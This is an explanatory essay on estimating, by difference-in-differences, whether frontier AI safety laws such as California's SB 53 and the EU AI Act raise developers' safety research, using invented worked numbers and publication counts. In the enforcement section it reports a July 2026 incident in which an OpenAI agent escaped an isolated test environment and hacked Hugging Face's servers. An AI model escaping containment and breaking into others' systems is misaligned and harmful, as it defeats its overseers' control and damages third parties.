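# Estimating whether AI regulation raises safety research: difference-in-differences on developers' exposure to the rules

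## What a difference-in-differences study of AI regulation estimates

Difference-in-differences is a statistical method for estimating the effect of a policy that was not assigned at random. The researcher measures how an outcome changed over the same period in a group bound by a rule and in a group not bound by it, then subtracts the second group's change from the first's. In *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, a guide for practitioners, Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) trace the method to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s. They also cite a count in which almost a quarter of the US National Bureau of Economic Research's empirical working papers in 2018 mentioned it.

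A difference-in-differences study of AI regulation estimates whether a legal mandate makes the developers it binds produce more research on making AI systems safe than they otherwise would. Recent AI laws suit this method because they bind only a few developers. California, New York and Illinois, for instance, all set thresholds at more than 10^26 operations to train a model and more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A *covered developer* is one on which a given law places duties. Researchers use *comparison developers*, which the law does not bind, to estimate what covered developers would have done without it.

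*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises what California and the EU require: published plans for managing catastrophic risk, incident reports, model evaluations, security for model weights, and protection for whistleblowers. It lists no requirement to do research. A developer might need new research to meet these duties, might meet them with work it had already done, or might even pay for compliance out of its research budget. The text of the laws therefore does not settle whether they raise safety research.

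Economic theory doesn't settle the direction of the effect either. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a game between the maker of a general-purpose model and a firm that adapts it for a particular use. A weak minimum standard on the adapting firm alone can make the final product less safe, because the maker can then do less on safety and rely on the other firm to make up the difference. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models competition among several adapting firms and finds that minimum standards raise safety investment, although strict ones cut profits and may drive the maker out of the market. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the simpler costs and competition in the earlier model. The compute thresholds above apply to makers of large models, and in a numerical example from Laufer and colleagues,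 a standard on the maker alone raises safety slightly. Theory therefore gives some reason to expect a positive effect, but very little idea of its size.

### Two simpler comparisons, and why they fail

Suppose there are 20 developers and a new law covers 5 of them. The table uses invented numbers to show the average number of safety papers per developer per quarter.

| | Before the bill | While the bill is pending | Once the law applies |
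|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers (5) | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Comparison developers (15) | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Comparing covered developers before and after the law gives its effect only if their output would otherwise have stayed the same. They went from 12 papers to 18, so on that assumption the law added 6. The assumption is hard to believe in AI safety. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. The conferences also grew, so the number of safety papers rose from roughly 35 to roughly 1,290. The American state laws came at the end of this period or after it, so a developer that published more safety papers in 2026 than in 2025 may have done so because the whole field was growing.

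The other simple approach is to compare the two groups only after the law applies. In the invented example, covered developers then publish 18 papers and the others 6, a gap of 12. But the gap was already 8 while the bill was pending. Thresholds on compute and revenue cover the largest developers, which have more researchers and would publish more of nearly everything with or without the law.

The same problem arises whenever the group of interest is unusual from the start. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a firm that told its programmers to double their output with AI, found that early adopters had been nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues before adopting it. The researchers therefore compared how the two groups changed rather than their levels.

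Baker and colleagues give a real example in which both shortcuts are badly misleading. In 2014 many US states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In the average county of those states, deaths per 100,000 adults rose from 419.2 in 2013 to 428.5 in 2014, so a before-and-after comparison would suggest that the expansion increased deaths. In 2014 those counties had 54.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 than counties in states that had not expanded, which would suggest that the expansion greatly reduced deaths, but the gap had already been 54.8 the year before. Deaths per 100,000 rose by 9.3 in the expansion states and 9.1 in the others. The difference between the unrounded changes is about 0.1, which is close to zero.

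### From potential outcomes to four averages

Let period 1 be the time while the bill is pending and period 2 the time once the law applies. Let $D_i = 1$ if the law covers developer $i$ and $D_i = 0$ if it does not. Each developer has two *potential outcomes* in each period $t$: $Y_{i,t}(1)$, the number of safety papers it would publish if the law came to cover it in period 2, and $Y_{i,t}(0)$, the number it would publish if the law did not. The effect of the law on developer $i$ in period $t$ is $Y_{i,t}(1) - Y_{i,t}(0)$. Nobody can observe this difference directly, because only one of the two outcomes occurs.

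What a difference-in-differences study aims at is an average of these effects over the covered developers, which economists call the average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT:

$$ATT = E[Y_{i,2}(1) \mid D_i = 1] - E[Y_{i,2}(0) \mid D_i = 1]$$

The symbol $E$ stands for an average and the bar means "among". The first term can be observed, and in the invented example it is the 18 papers that covered developers publish. The second is the number of papers the same developers would have published in the same quarter without the law, which no dataset contains. Three assumptions let the researcher estimate it.

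*Parallel trends* is the assumption that, without the law, both groups' outcomes would have changed by the same amount:

$$E[Y_{i,2}(0) - Y_{i,1}(0) \mid D_i = 1] = E[Y_{i,2}(0) - Y_{i,1}(0) \mid D_i = 0]$$

*No anticipation* means that covered developers did not respond before the duties applied, so that their output in period 1 is what it would have been with no law coming:

$$Y_{i,1}(1) = Y_{i,1}(0) \quad \text{for every covered developer}$$

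*No spillovers* means that a developer's output depends on whether the law covers that developer, and on nobody else's coverage:

$$Y_{i,t}(D_1, D_2, \ldots, D_N) = Y_{i,t}(D_i)$$

Now the missing number follows. By no anticipation, the 12 papers that covered developers published in period 1 are a fair starting point. By no spillovers, the comparison developers' move from 4 to 6 shows how output changes without a law. By parallel trends, covered developers would have made the same move of 2 papers. They would have reached 14. They published 18, so the law added 4. In general form, with bars for the averages in the data:

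$$\widehat{ATT} = (\bar{Y}_{\text{covered},2} - \bar{Y}_{\text{covered},1}) - (\bar{Y}_{\text{comparison},2} - \bar{Y}_{\text{comparison},1})$$

$$(18 - 12) - (6 - 4) = 4$$

That is 4 extra papers per covered developer per quarter, or 20 a quarter across the five. The estimate applies only to those five, so it can't be used to predict how the other fifteen would respond if a legislature lowered its thresholds to cover them.

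The average effect also depends on how developers are weighted. An unweighted mean counts each developer once, while a mean weighted by research staff counts a lab of a thousand researchers a hundred times as heavily as a lab of ten. In the Medicaid data, Baker and colleagues get 0.1 extra deaths per 100,000 when every county counts equally and 2.6 fewer when counties are weighted by population. Both calculations are correct, but the first describes the average county and the second the average adult. Researchers studying AI developers must likewise specify whether their estimate is for the typical covered firm or the typical safety researcher inside one.

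### How the assumptions can fail

Parallel trends is weaker than it may look. It allows covered developers to be bigger, richer and more interested in safety than the rest, as long as these differences hold steady. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, give a simple model in which it holds:

$$Y_{i,t}(0) = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

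Here $\alpha_i$ is a fixed level for each developer, $\lambda_t$ is a movement common to all developers, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is everything else. The estimate is not biased if a law selects developers on $\alpha_i$, but it can be if the law selects them on factors that also move $\varepsilon_{i,t}$. AI laws plausibly do this, since a threshold based on the preceding calendar year's revenue first covers a company just after it has grown, when it is probably hiring safety researchers along with everyone else.

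A less familiar weakness is that the estimate depends on whether growth is measured in papers or in percent. In the invented example, the comparison developers rose from 4 papers to 6, an increase of two papers, or 50 percent. If covered developers would also have added two papers without the law, they would have gone from 12 to 14, and since they actually reached 18, the law added 4. If they would instead have grown by 50 percent, they would have reached 18 anyway, and the law added nothing. Baker and colleagues warn that trends that are parallel in one unit need not be parallel in another, and they suggest defending the choice of unit with a theory of how the outcome grows. Safety research has multiplied within a few years, so proportional growth seems to me at least as natural a guess as a fixed number of added papers per developer. A study that reported only the estimate of 4 would leave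 out the most important thing about it, which is that it depends on the choice of unit.

Anticipation is hard to rule out because developers read bills long before the duties in them apply. In the invented example, covered developers went from 10 papers to 12 while the bill was pending, and comparison developers stayed at 4. Perhaps the covered firms were preparing for the law. Or perhaps they were on a steeper path anyway. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) proves that the data alone cannot separate these two explanations, and gives a compact formula for what each does to the result:

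$$ATT = \text{estimate} + \text{anticipation} - \text{trend violation}$$

If the 2 extra papers were early preparation, the starting point of 12 was too high, and the true effect is 4 + 2 = 6. If they came from a steeper trend that continued for another period, the true effect is 4 − 2 = 2. Without a limit on the size of the two errors, the same four averages are compatible with any effect.

Many accounts mention spillovers only in passing. *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) gives their absence the same standing as the other two assumptions, but Baker and colleagues put it in a footnote, which is reasonable for counties and health insurance. AI developers, however, hire from the same small pool of researchers and read each other's papers. If one of the comparison developers' 2 extra papers came from copying covered firms, the estimate of 4 is too low by 1. If covered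 firms hired away the comparison firms' safety staff, the estimate is too high. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) restates parallel trends for such cases, requiring the trends to match in a world where no unit is treated and no unit is affected by another unit's treatment. For an AI law, that means a world without the law, rather than one where the law exists but doesn't cover a particular developer.

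### The same estimate as a regression

Researchers usually get the estimate from a regression, because the software then supplies measures of uncertainty as well. The standard form is

$$Y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta \, (D_i \times Post_t) + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

where $Post_t$ equals 1 once the law applies and 0 before. The developer effect $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever is constant about each developer, the period effect $\lambda_t$ absorbs whatever moves all developers together, and $\beta$ is the extra change among covered developers. With two groups, two periods and the same developers in both, $\beta$ equals the difference of the four averages exactly.

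The arithmetic is easier to see with group averages in place of the individual developer effects. In the invented example, the comparison group starts at 4, covered developers start 8 higher, and time adds 2 to both groups. That would put covered developers at 14, but they end at 18, so $\beta$ is 4.

The regression no longer matches the simple subtraction when laws start at different dates for different developers. It then also uses developers that a law already binds as a comparison group for developers that come under one later. If the effect of the first law is still growing, the regression subtracts that growth from the effect of the second, and in bad cases $\beta$ can be negative even when every true effect is positive. To check how often this matters, Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-ran 1,430 specifications from 116 economics papers with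 newer estimators that avoid the problem. The sign flipped in 12.0 to 14.9 percent of comparisons, depending on the estimator, but only 2.8 to 3.9 percent had both a sign flip and a statistically significant difference between the two estimates.

That is reassuring for economics in general but less so for studies of AI laws, because Hull's comparisons exclude specifications with fewer than ten effective clusters (roughly, the number of independent groups the estimate depends on). A study with five covered developers could easily have fewer than ten.

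### More safety research, a larger safety share, safer systems

So far $Y$ has been a count of safety papers. People who ask whether regulation "works" often mean its effect on some other outcome, and the estimated effect of the same law can differ depending on which outcome is measured.

If the covered developers' total research output rose from 60 papers a quarter to 90 while their safety papers rose from 12 to 18, their *safety share*, safety output divided by all research output, would stay at 20 percent. If the total had stayed at 60, the share would have risen to 30 percent. Anyone who worries that safety work is falling behind capabilities work will care more about the share than the number of safety papers.

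Researchers can also change what they work on without producing less, and a study that measures only total output would miss the change. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) applied difference-in-differences to outside security researchers after the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of AI-assisted searches for software flaws. Researchers who had worked on the code in the programme moved toward other code, where they did not have to compete with the vendors' own AI-assisted searches. Their total output did not change at the launch and rose somewhat after the programme expanded.

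The safety share of a lab's publications can also mislead, because it can change with the amount of other research the lab publishes even if its safety output stays the same. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) classified the titles of publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that Anthropic's safety share fell steadily. The author says that safety research may not have shrunk, and that the people building products may just have started publishing more.

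The study's estimate is even further removed from whether systems become safer, because a paper improves safety only if it contains something that works and a developer uses it. Silva found that 94 percent of the safety papers in the conference sample rely on automated metrics and only 11 percent mention harms that affect society directly, so even a large increase in papers could fail to show how much changes for the people who use the systems. A developer may also make its systems safer without publishing any research, for example by securing its model weights or letting outside evaluators in.

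In their theoretical models, Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a property of the finished product, and Tsoy treats safety investment as the amount of data used in safety training. Neither model includes research papers, so an estimate of 4 extra papers per quarter would neither confirm nor refute their predictions about mandates. To test those predictions, a researcher could keep the estimator and the three assumptions but replace $Y$ with another outcome, such as the rate at which outside testers get a developer's AI models to misbehave.

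## Which developers each AI law binds, and from when

Real AI laws overlap, whereas the invented example has one law, one starting date and two separate groups of developers. A company that trained a very large model and offered it worldwide came under European duties in August 2025 and under Californian and South Korean ones in January 2026, and New York and Illinois will add theirs in January 2027. The table lists these laws and three Californian bills: SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and AB 1 and SB 27, which legislators introduced in December 2026.

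| Law or bill | Whom it binds | Main duties | From proposal to signature | Duties apply | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers that place such a model on the EU market | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, copyright policy, summary of training data | Proposed April 2021; passed March and May 2024; signed June 2024 | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) | From 2 August 2026 |
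| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or of models the Commission designates | The above, plus model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | As above | As above | As above |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties only above 500 million dollars in revenue | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Introduced 7 January 2025; passed 13 September; signed 29 September | 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2026 |
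| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | Introduced March 2025; passed June; signed 19 December; amendments signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Much as in California, plus independent audits | Enacted 2026 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | From January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | For the safety duties, developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident monitoring, reports to the ministry | Passed 26 December 2024; promulgated 21 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | Fines only after a grace period of at least a year |
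| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over 100 million dollars to train | Safety protocol, ability to shut a model down, yearly audits | Introduced February 2024; passed August; vetoed September | Never | Never |
| California AB 1 | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | SB 53's duties, tightened, plus evaluators inside the company | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Pending | Pending |
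| California SB 27 | Frontier developers | Minimum spending on safety and security, limits on compute for AI research, monthly reports | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Pending | Pending |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. Every provider of such a model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, although open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, and has no revenue test. *Toward a Federal Framework*,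 a comparison of nine state, European and industry frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state law.

Developers first heard of these duties well after the law was proposed. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers developed the present rules after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and settled them in a political agreement in December 2023. A researcher who dated exposure from 2021 would treat developers as facing a pending law for more than two years before anyone knew of a 10^25 threshold.

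The date when duties start to bind a developer depends partly on its own release schedule. Duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. These dates apply to models, but a study of safety research compares developers. A developer that released a new systemic-risk model in autumn 2025 came under the full duties at once, while a rival still selling only an older model did not. A company that disliked the rules could also delay a release. A researcher can avoid this problem by using August 2025 as the starting date for every developer, whatever it released. No developer could choose that date, though using it blurs the effect somewhat because some developers then count as covered before any duty reaches them.

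### California's two attempts

SB 53 is California's second attempt to regulate the largest models. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have placed obligations on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Researchers can use the bill to check the difference-in-differences method. SB 1047 never took effect, so if the developers it would have covered published more safety research around that time, the increase must have another cause, which could include preparation for a law they expected.

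Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a year later. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text, which defines two tiers of developer. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than 500 million dollars in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small lab that a large company controls is in the upper tier.

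All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. They may not retaliate against employees who disclose certain dangers. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, and review it every year. This document describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. Large developers' transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments and the results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

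SB 53 defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Much of what researchers call AI safety, such as work on bias or false answers, has no obvious connection to the law's duties. If SB 53 affects research, the effect should appear first in work on dangerous capabilities, security and control.

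Civil penalties, at most one million dollars per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. The law therefore only weakly binds a company with a 10^26 model and 200 million dollars in revenue, which must publish transparency reports but faces no such penalty if it doesn't.

The revenue threshold between the tiers changed while the bill was pending. A California Assembly committee analysis describes amendments that set it at $100 million, compared with $500 million in the final law. For part of 2025, a company with revenue of $300 million would therefore have had reason to expect the heavier duties, which the final law did not impose on it. The threshold may change again, because by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies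 the law should cover among the choices California still faces in implementing it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill placed broad obligations on large models without enough detail, and the amendments addressed this by bringing the Act close to California's law. The amendments also changed whom the Act binds. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. The final version uses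 California's definition instead.

That leaves a researcher with several candidate dates. Developers knew in June 2025 that New York would probably regulate them, but the text was not final until 27 March 2026, and its duties start on 1 January 2027. The duties may grow after that, because the Act lets a new state office make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) points out. The remaining differences from California's law are modest. CSIS lists New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and its lack of whistleblower protection.

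Illinois's SB 315 uses the same thresholds as the other two states, and its duties also begin in January 2027. Its main addition is an independent audit, compulsory from 2028. CSIS recounts that legislators removed an outside evaluation requirement from an early version of New York's RAISE Act after fierce opposition, while California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. In those two states, developers don't have to use outside evaluators but must disclose how far they did. The Illinois audits are the only large duty added to SB 53 by the New York and Illinois laws that has its own starting date, so a researcher has the best chance of isolating their effect.

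### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, three weeks after SB 53. It covers many uses of AI, but its safety duties apply only to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Its fines cannot exceed 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, and the government has promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

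A developer already preparing for California's law probably had little more to do for Korea's. But both laws start in the same quarter for the same large companies, so comparing developers in quarterly data cannot separate the two laws' effects.

### No enacted US law orders research

SB 53 does not order developers to do research. It mentions research in connection with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, but that is a state project and depends on funding from the legislature. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, another Washington think tank, describes the New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, like California's. The measures CSIS finds across the state laws are frameworks, their publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation, and do not include research.

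The risk assessment is the requirement closest to a research duty. A company needs tests to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it may have to invent one if no good test exists. The EU comes closer to requiring research than the American states do, because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to use evaluation methods that reflect the state of the art. But a developer can still comply by running tests that others designed and publishing only the required summary.

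SB 53 also gives developers some control over their obligations. A large frontier developer must comply with the framework it has written, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. If it promises in the framework to study how models evade monitoring, for example, it is legally bound to do so. It can drop the promise later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise little, so the law could in principle make public research commitments rarer without changing the research itself.

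State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on 7 December 2026. According to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the bill, it would set minimum spending on safety and security, cap the share of compute that developers may use for AI research and development, and make them wait before using new models for that work. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, adds that developers would have to report every month how they divide their compute between safety research and advancing the technology, and that independent evaluators would check the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could also require a company to do more research into the risks of its products.

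SB 27 would change the question that a study of mandates and safety research has to answer. Under SB 53, it is uncertain whether developers do any additional research at all. A binding spending minimum would almost automatically raise reported spending at any developer that had been below it, and a researcher would want to know whether the money produced new findings or the company had merely relabelled existing work. The monthly reports would provide valuable data on the safety share, but only for covered developers and only after the law applied.

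### Enforcement so far

Enforcement has barely begun. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first requests for information in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine the models' providers. Those fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with 20 billion dollars in revenue could therefore be fined up to 600 million dollars in Europe, compared with one million per violation in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the same cap of one million for New York. If developers respond to the size of possible fines, August 2026 may matter more than any of the American dates.

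California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is still monitoring compliance with SB 53, White reports. The state's largest action against a frontier developer arose from a hack in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. The law's definitions help explain why. For example, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

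Bonta opened an investigation anyway. His office announced a subpoena to OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and he sued on 16 November. Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits from the risky ones. Public nuisance law has no compute threshold, so a much smaller developer could face the same accusation.

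This sequence would complicate a study of SB 53. OpenAI is far above both of the law's thresholds, and a company spokesperson told Boone that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Many datasets would count such reports as safety output, though they appeared at a covered developer in the law's first year for a reason that has little to do with the law. In the invented example, suppose a similar incident led one of the five covered developers to publish 5 more safety papers a quarter. The group's average would rise by 1, so 25% of the estimated effect of 4 would come from the incident.

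A researcher will also find it hard to check which developers comply. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests, and the state's annual reports on incidents, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised totals. Developers also can't be sure that the state laws will last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and CSIS notes that an executive order of December 2025 created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A developer that doesn't expect a law to last has less reason to hire a safety team in response.

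### State and EU borders do not divide the developers

AI laws apply to developers according to the markets they serve rather than where their offices are, so researchers can't sort developers by location as they could sort counties by state in the Medicaid study.

The EU Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. New York's law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's SB 53 defines frontier developers by compute, and large frontier developers by both compute and revenue. Neither definition mentions location. In practice, California can act only against companies with some connection to the state, but it would be unusual for a large AI company to have no customers there.

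A large developer in Texas or London that sells to Californians therefore can't serve as a comparison for SB 53, but a San Francisco start-up with a small model can. A developer could avoid a law by staying out of the market it covers, but that choice would probably be related to how much safety work the developer wanted to do. That leaves a comparison between large developers and smaller ones. Size is also one of the most likely reasons for safety research to grow at different rates, so the way these laws define coverage makes the parallel-trends assumption especially hard to defend.

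### The state laws add duties more than developers

The frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois have nearly the same thresholds as California's, so they will mostly regulate companies that California has regulated since January 2026. The three laws therefore don't provide three separate tests of the effect. When states adopt a policy at different times, a researcher can usually check whether the effect repeats because each new date brings in new units, but here the number of covered developers hardly changes.

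To see what a study could still learn, extend the invented example by a year. Suppose that in 2027 the covered developers go from 18 safety papers a quarter to 21, and the comparison developers from 6 to 7:

$$(21 - 18) - (7 - 6) = 2$$

The estimated effect of 2 papers can't be attributed to New York's law alone, because Illinois's duties begin in the same month for the same companies. It is the combined effect of the two laws only if the effect of California's SB 53 had stopped growing by the end of 2026. If developers were still hiring in response to SB 53 after that, some of the 2 papers are due to it.

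Many of the same companies also have agreements with the federal government. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. These agreements are voluntary, but they may lead to safety research just as a law might, and those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came in the same year as SB 53.

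The EU Act also covers developers that SB 53 does not. A company whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train has systemic-risk duties in Europe but none under SB 53. It belongs in the comparison group in a study of SB 53, even though it is regulated in Europe. The European duties drop out of the estimate only if they change safety research by the same amount in both groups. Even then, the estimate is the effect of adding SB 53 for developers already under EU rules, not the effect of regulation compared with none.

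AB 1, the other Californian bill of December 2026, would provide a better test than the New York and Illinois laws. The bill, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would place evaluators inside companies and, according to Mowshowitz, lower SB 53's training threshold to 10^25 FLOP. Developers with models between the old and new thresholds would then come under Californian law for the first time, a year or more after the largest companies. A researcher could compare them with developers that remained below the new threshold.

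## Measuring safety research when the law changes what gets published

The invented example starts with a finished count of safety papers. A researcher studying real developers has to make that count, and the laws make counting harder because much of what they require is published paperwork about safety. If the count includes this paperwork, SB 53 will appear to have raised safety research even if the companies' researchers did no more of it than before.

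A study could also use an outcome other than papers. The table lists six candidates and ways each could rise without the developer doing more safety work.

| Outcome | What it captures | How it could rise without more safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | Finished research that outsiders can read | The developer publishes old internal work, or splits one project into several papers |
| Safety share | How published research divides between safety and everything else | The developer publishes less of everything else |
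| Safety staff | People employed to do the work | The developer moves compliance or policy staff into a "safety" department |
| Safety compute | Computing power that goes into safety work | The developer relabels ordinary training or testing |
| Evaluations run | How much a developer tests its models | The developer repeats old automated tests, or releases more models |
| Expert grades | Safety practices as outside reviewers judge them | The developer publishes better policies and answers questionnaires |

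Papers have the most data behind them, and the data go back years before any of the laws.

### What existing counts of papers found

The largest counts cover academic conferences. A 2026 tracker covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3 percent of that year's papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3 percent), not yet including NeurIPS 2026. The tracker's 2025 share was 6.1 percent, close to the 6.4 percent that Silva found across ten conferences.

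The two counts agree much less on particular topics. The tracker has 55 papers on evaluating dangerous capabilities, while Silva's dataset has 11. Some of the difference comes from 2026, which only the tracker covers, and some probably comes from sorting papers into topics differently. For a study of SB 53, counts for topics like this one matter more than the total, since the law is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In Silva's count, dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk, deceptive models and methods of control together account for 28 papers, or 1.3 percent of the safety total, so even if developers doubled their work in all these areas, the total would rise by only 1.3 percent.

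Conference papers are also a weak measure of individual developers' safety research. Of the tracker's 2,328 safety papers, 107 have an author from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. Papers reach a conference months after submission, which makes it harder to date any response to a law. Much safety work appears only in preprints, reports or blog posts.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, started from institutions instead. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities, and used a language model to identify the 1,178 on safety and reliability. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the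 companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. A study of AI laws should divide credit the same way, because otherwise a developer could raise its count by lending one employee to each of a dozen outside projects.

These percentages are higher than those from the conferences partly because Strauss and colleagues define safety research more broadly. They include research on bias and on problems that appear after a product's release, much of which Silva assigns to ethics or general reliability. Neither definition is wrong, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is closer to Silva's narrower one.

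The database that Strauss and colleagues relied on most contained no Anthropic papers. They added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but did not search Meta's site by hand, so they probably undercounted Meta's papers. Difference-in-differences cancels out a gap in coverage between two groups of developers only if that gap stays constant over time.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, includes a stricter list of safety research. The list covers research that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It excludes capabilities research, model cards (the technical summaries released with new models) and papers on hallucinations.

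| Safety publications | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic has the most publications on this list but the fewest of the three leading labs in the conference tracker. It publishes much of its research on its own websites, which a conference count does not include.

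The last column covers the first months after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Google DeepMind had 7 papers in five months, which put it on course for about 17 in the year, nearly double its 2025 figure. Anthropic was on course for 19, almost the same as the year before. But the people compiling the list changed shortly before the law took effect, so any change in how generously they counted could look like an effect of the law. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the tracking site AI Lab Watch, built the list up to July 2025. The institute's staff then extended it and added the entries for xAI, Mistral and the three Chinese companies.

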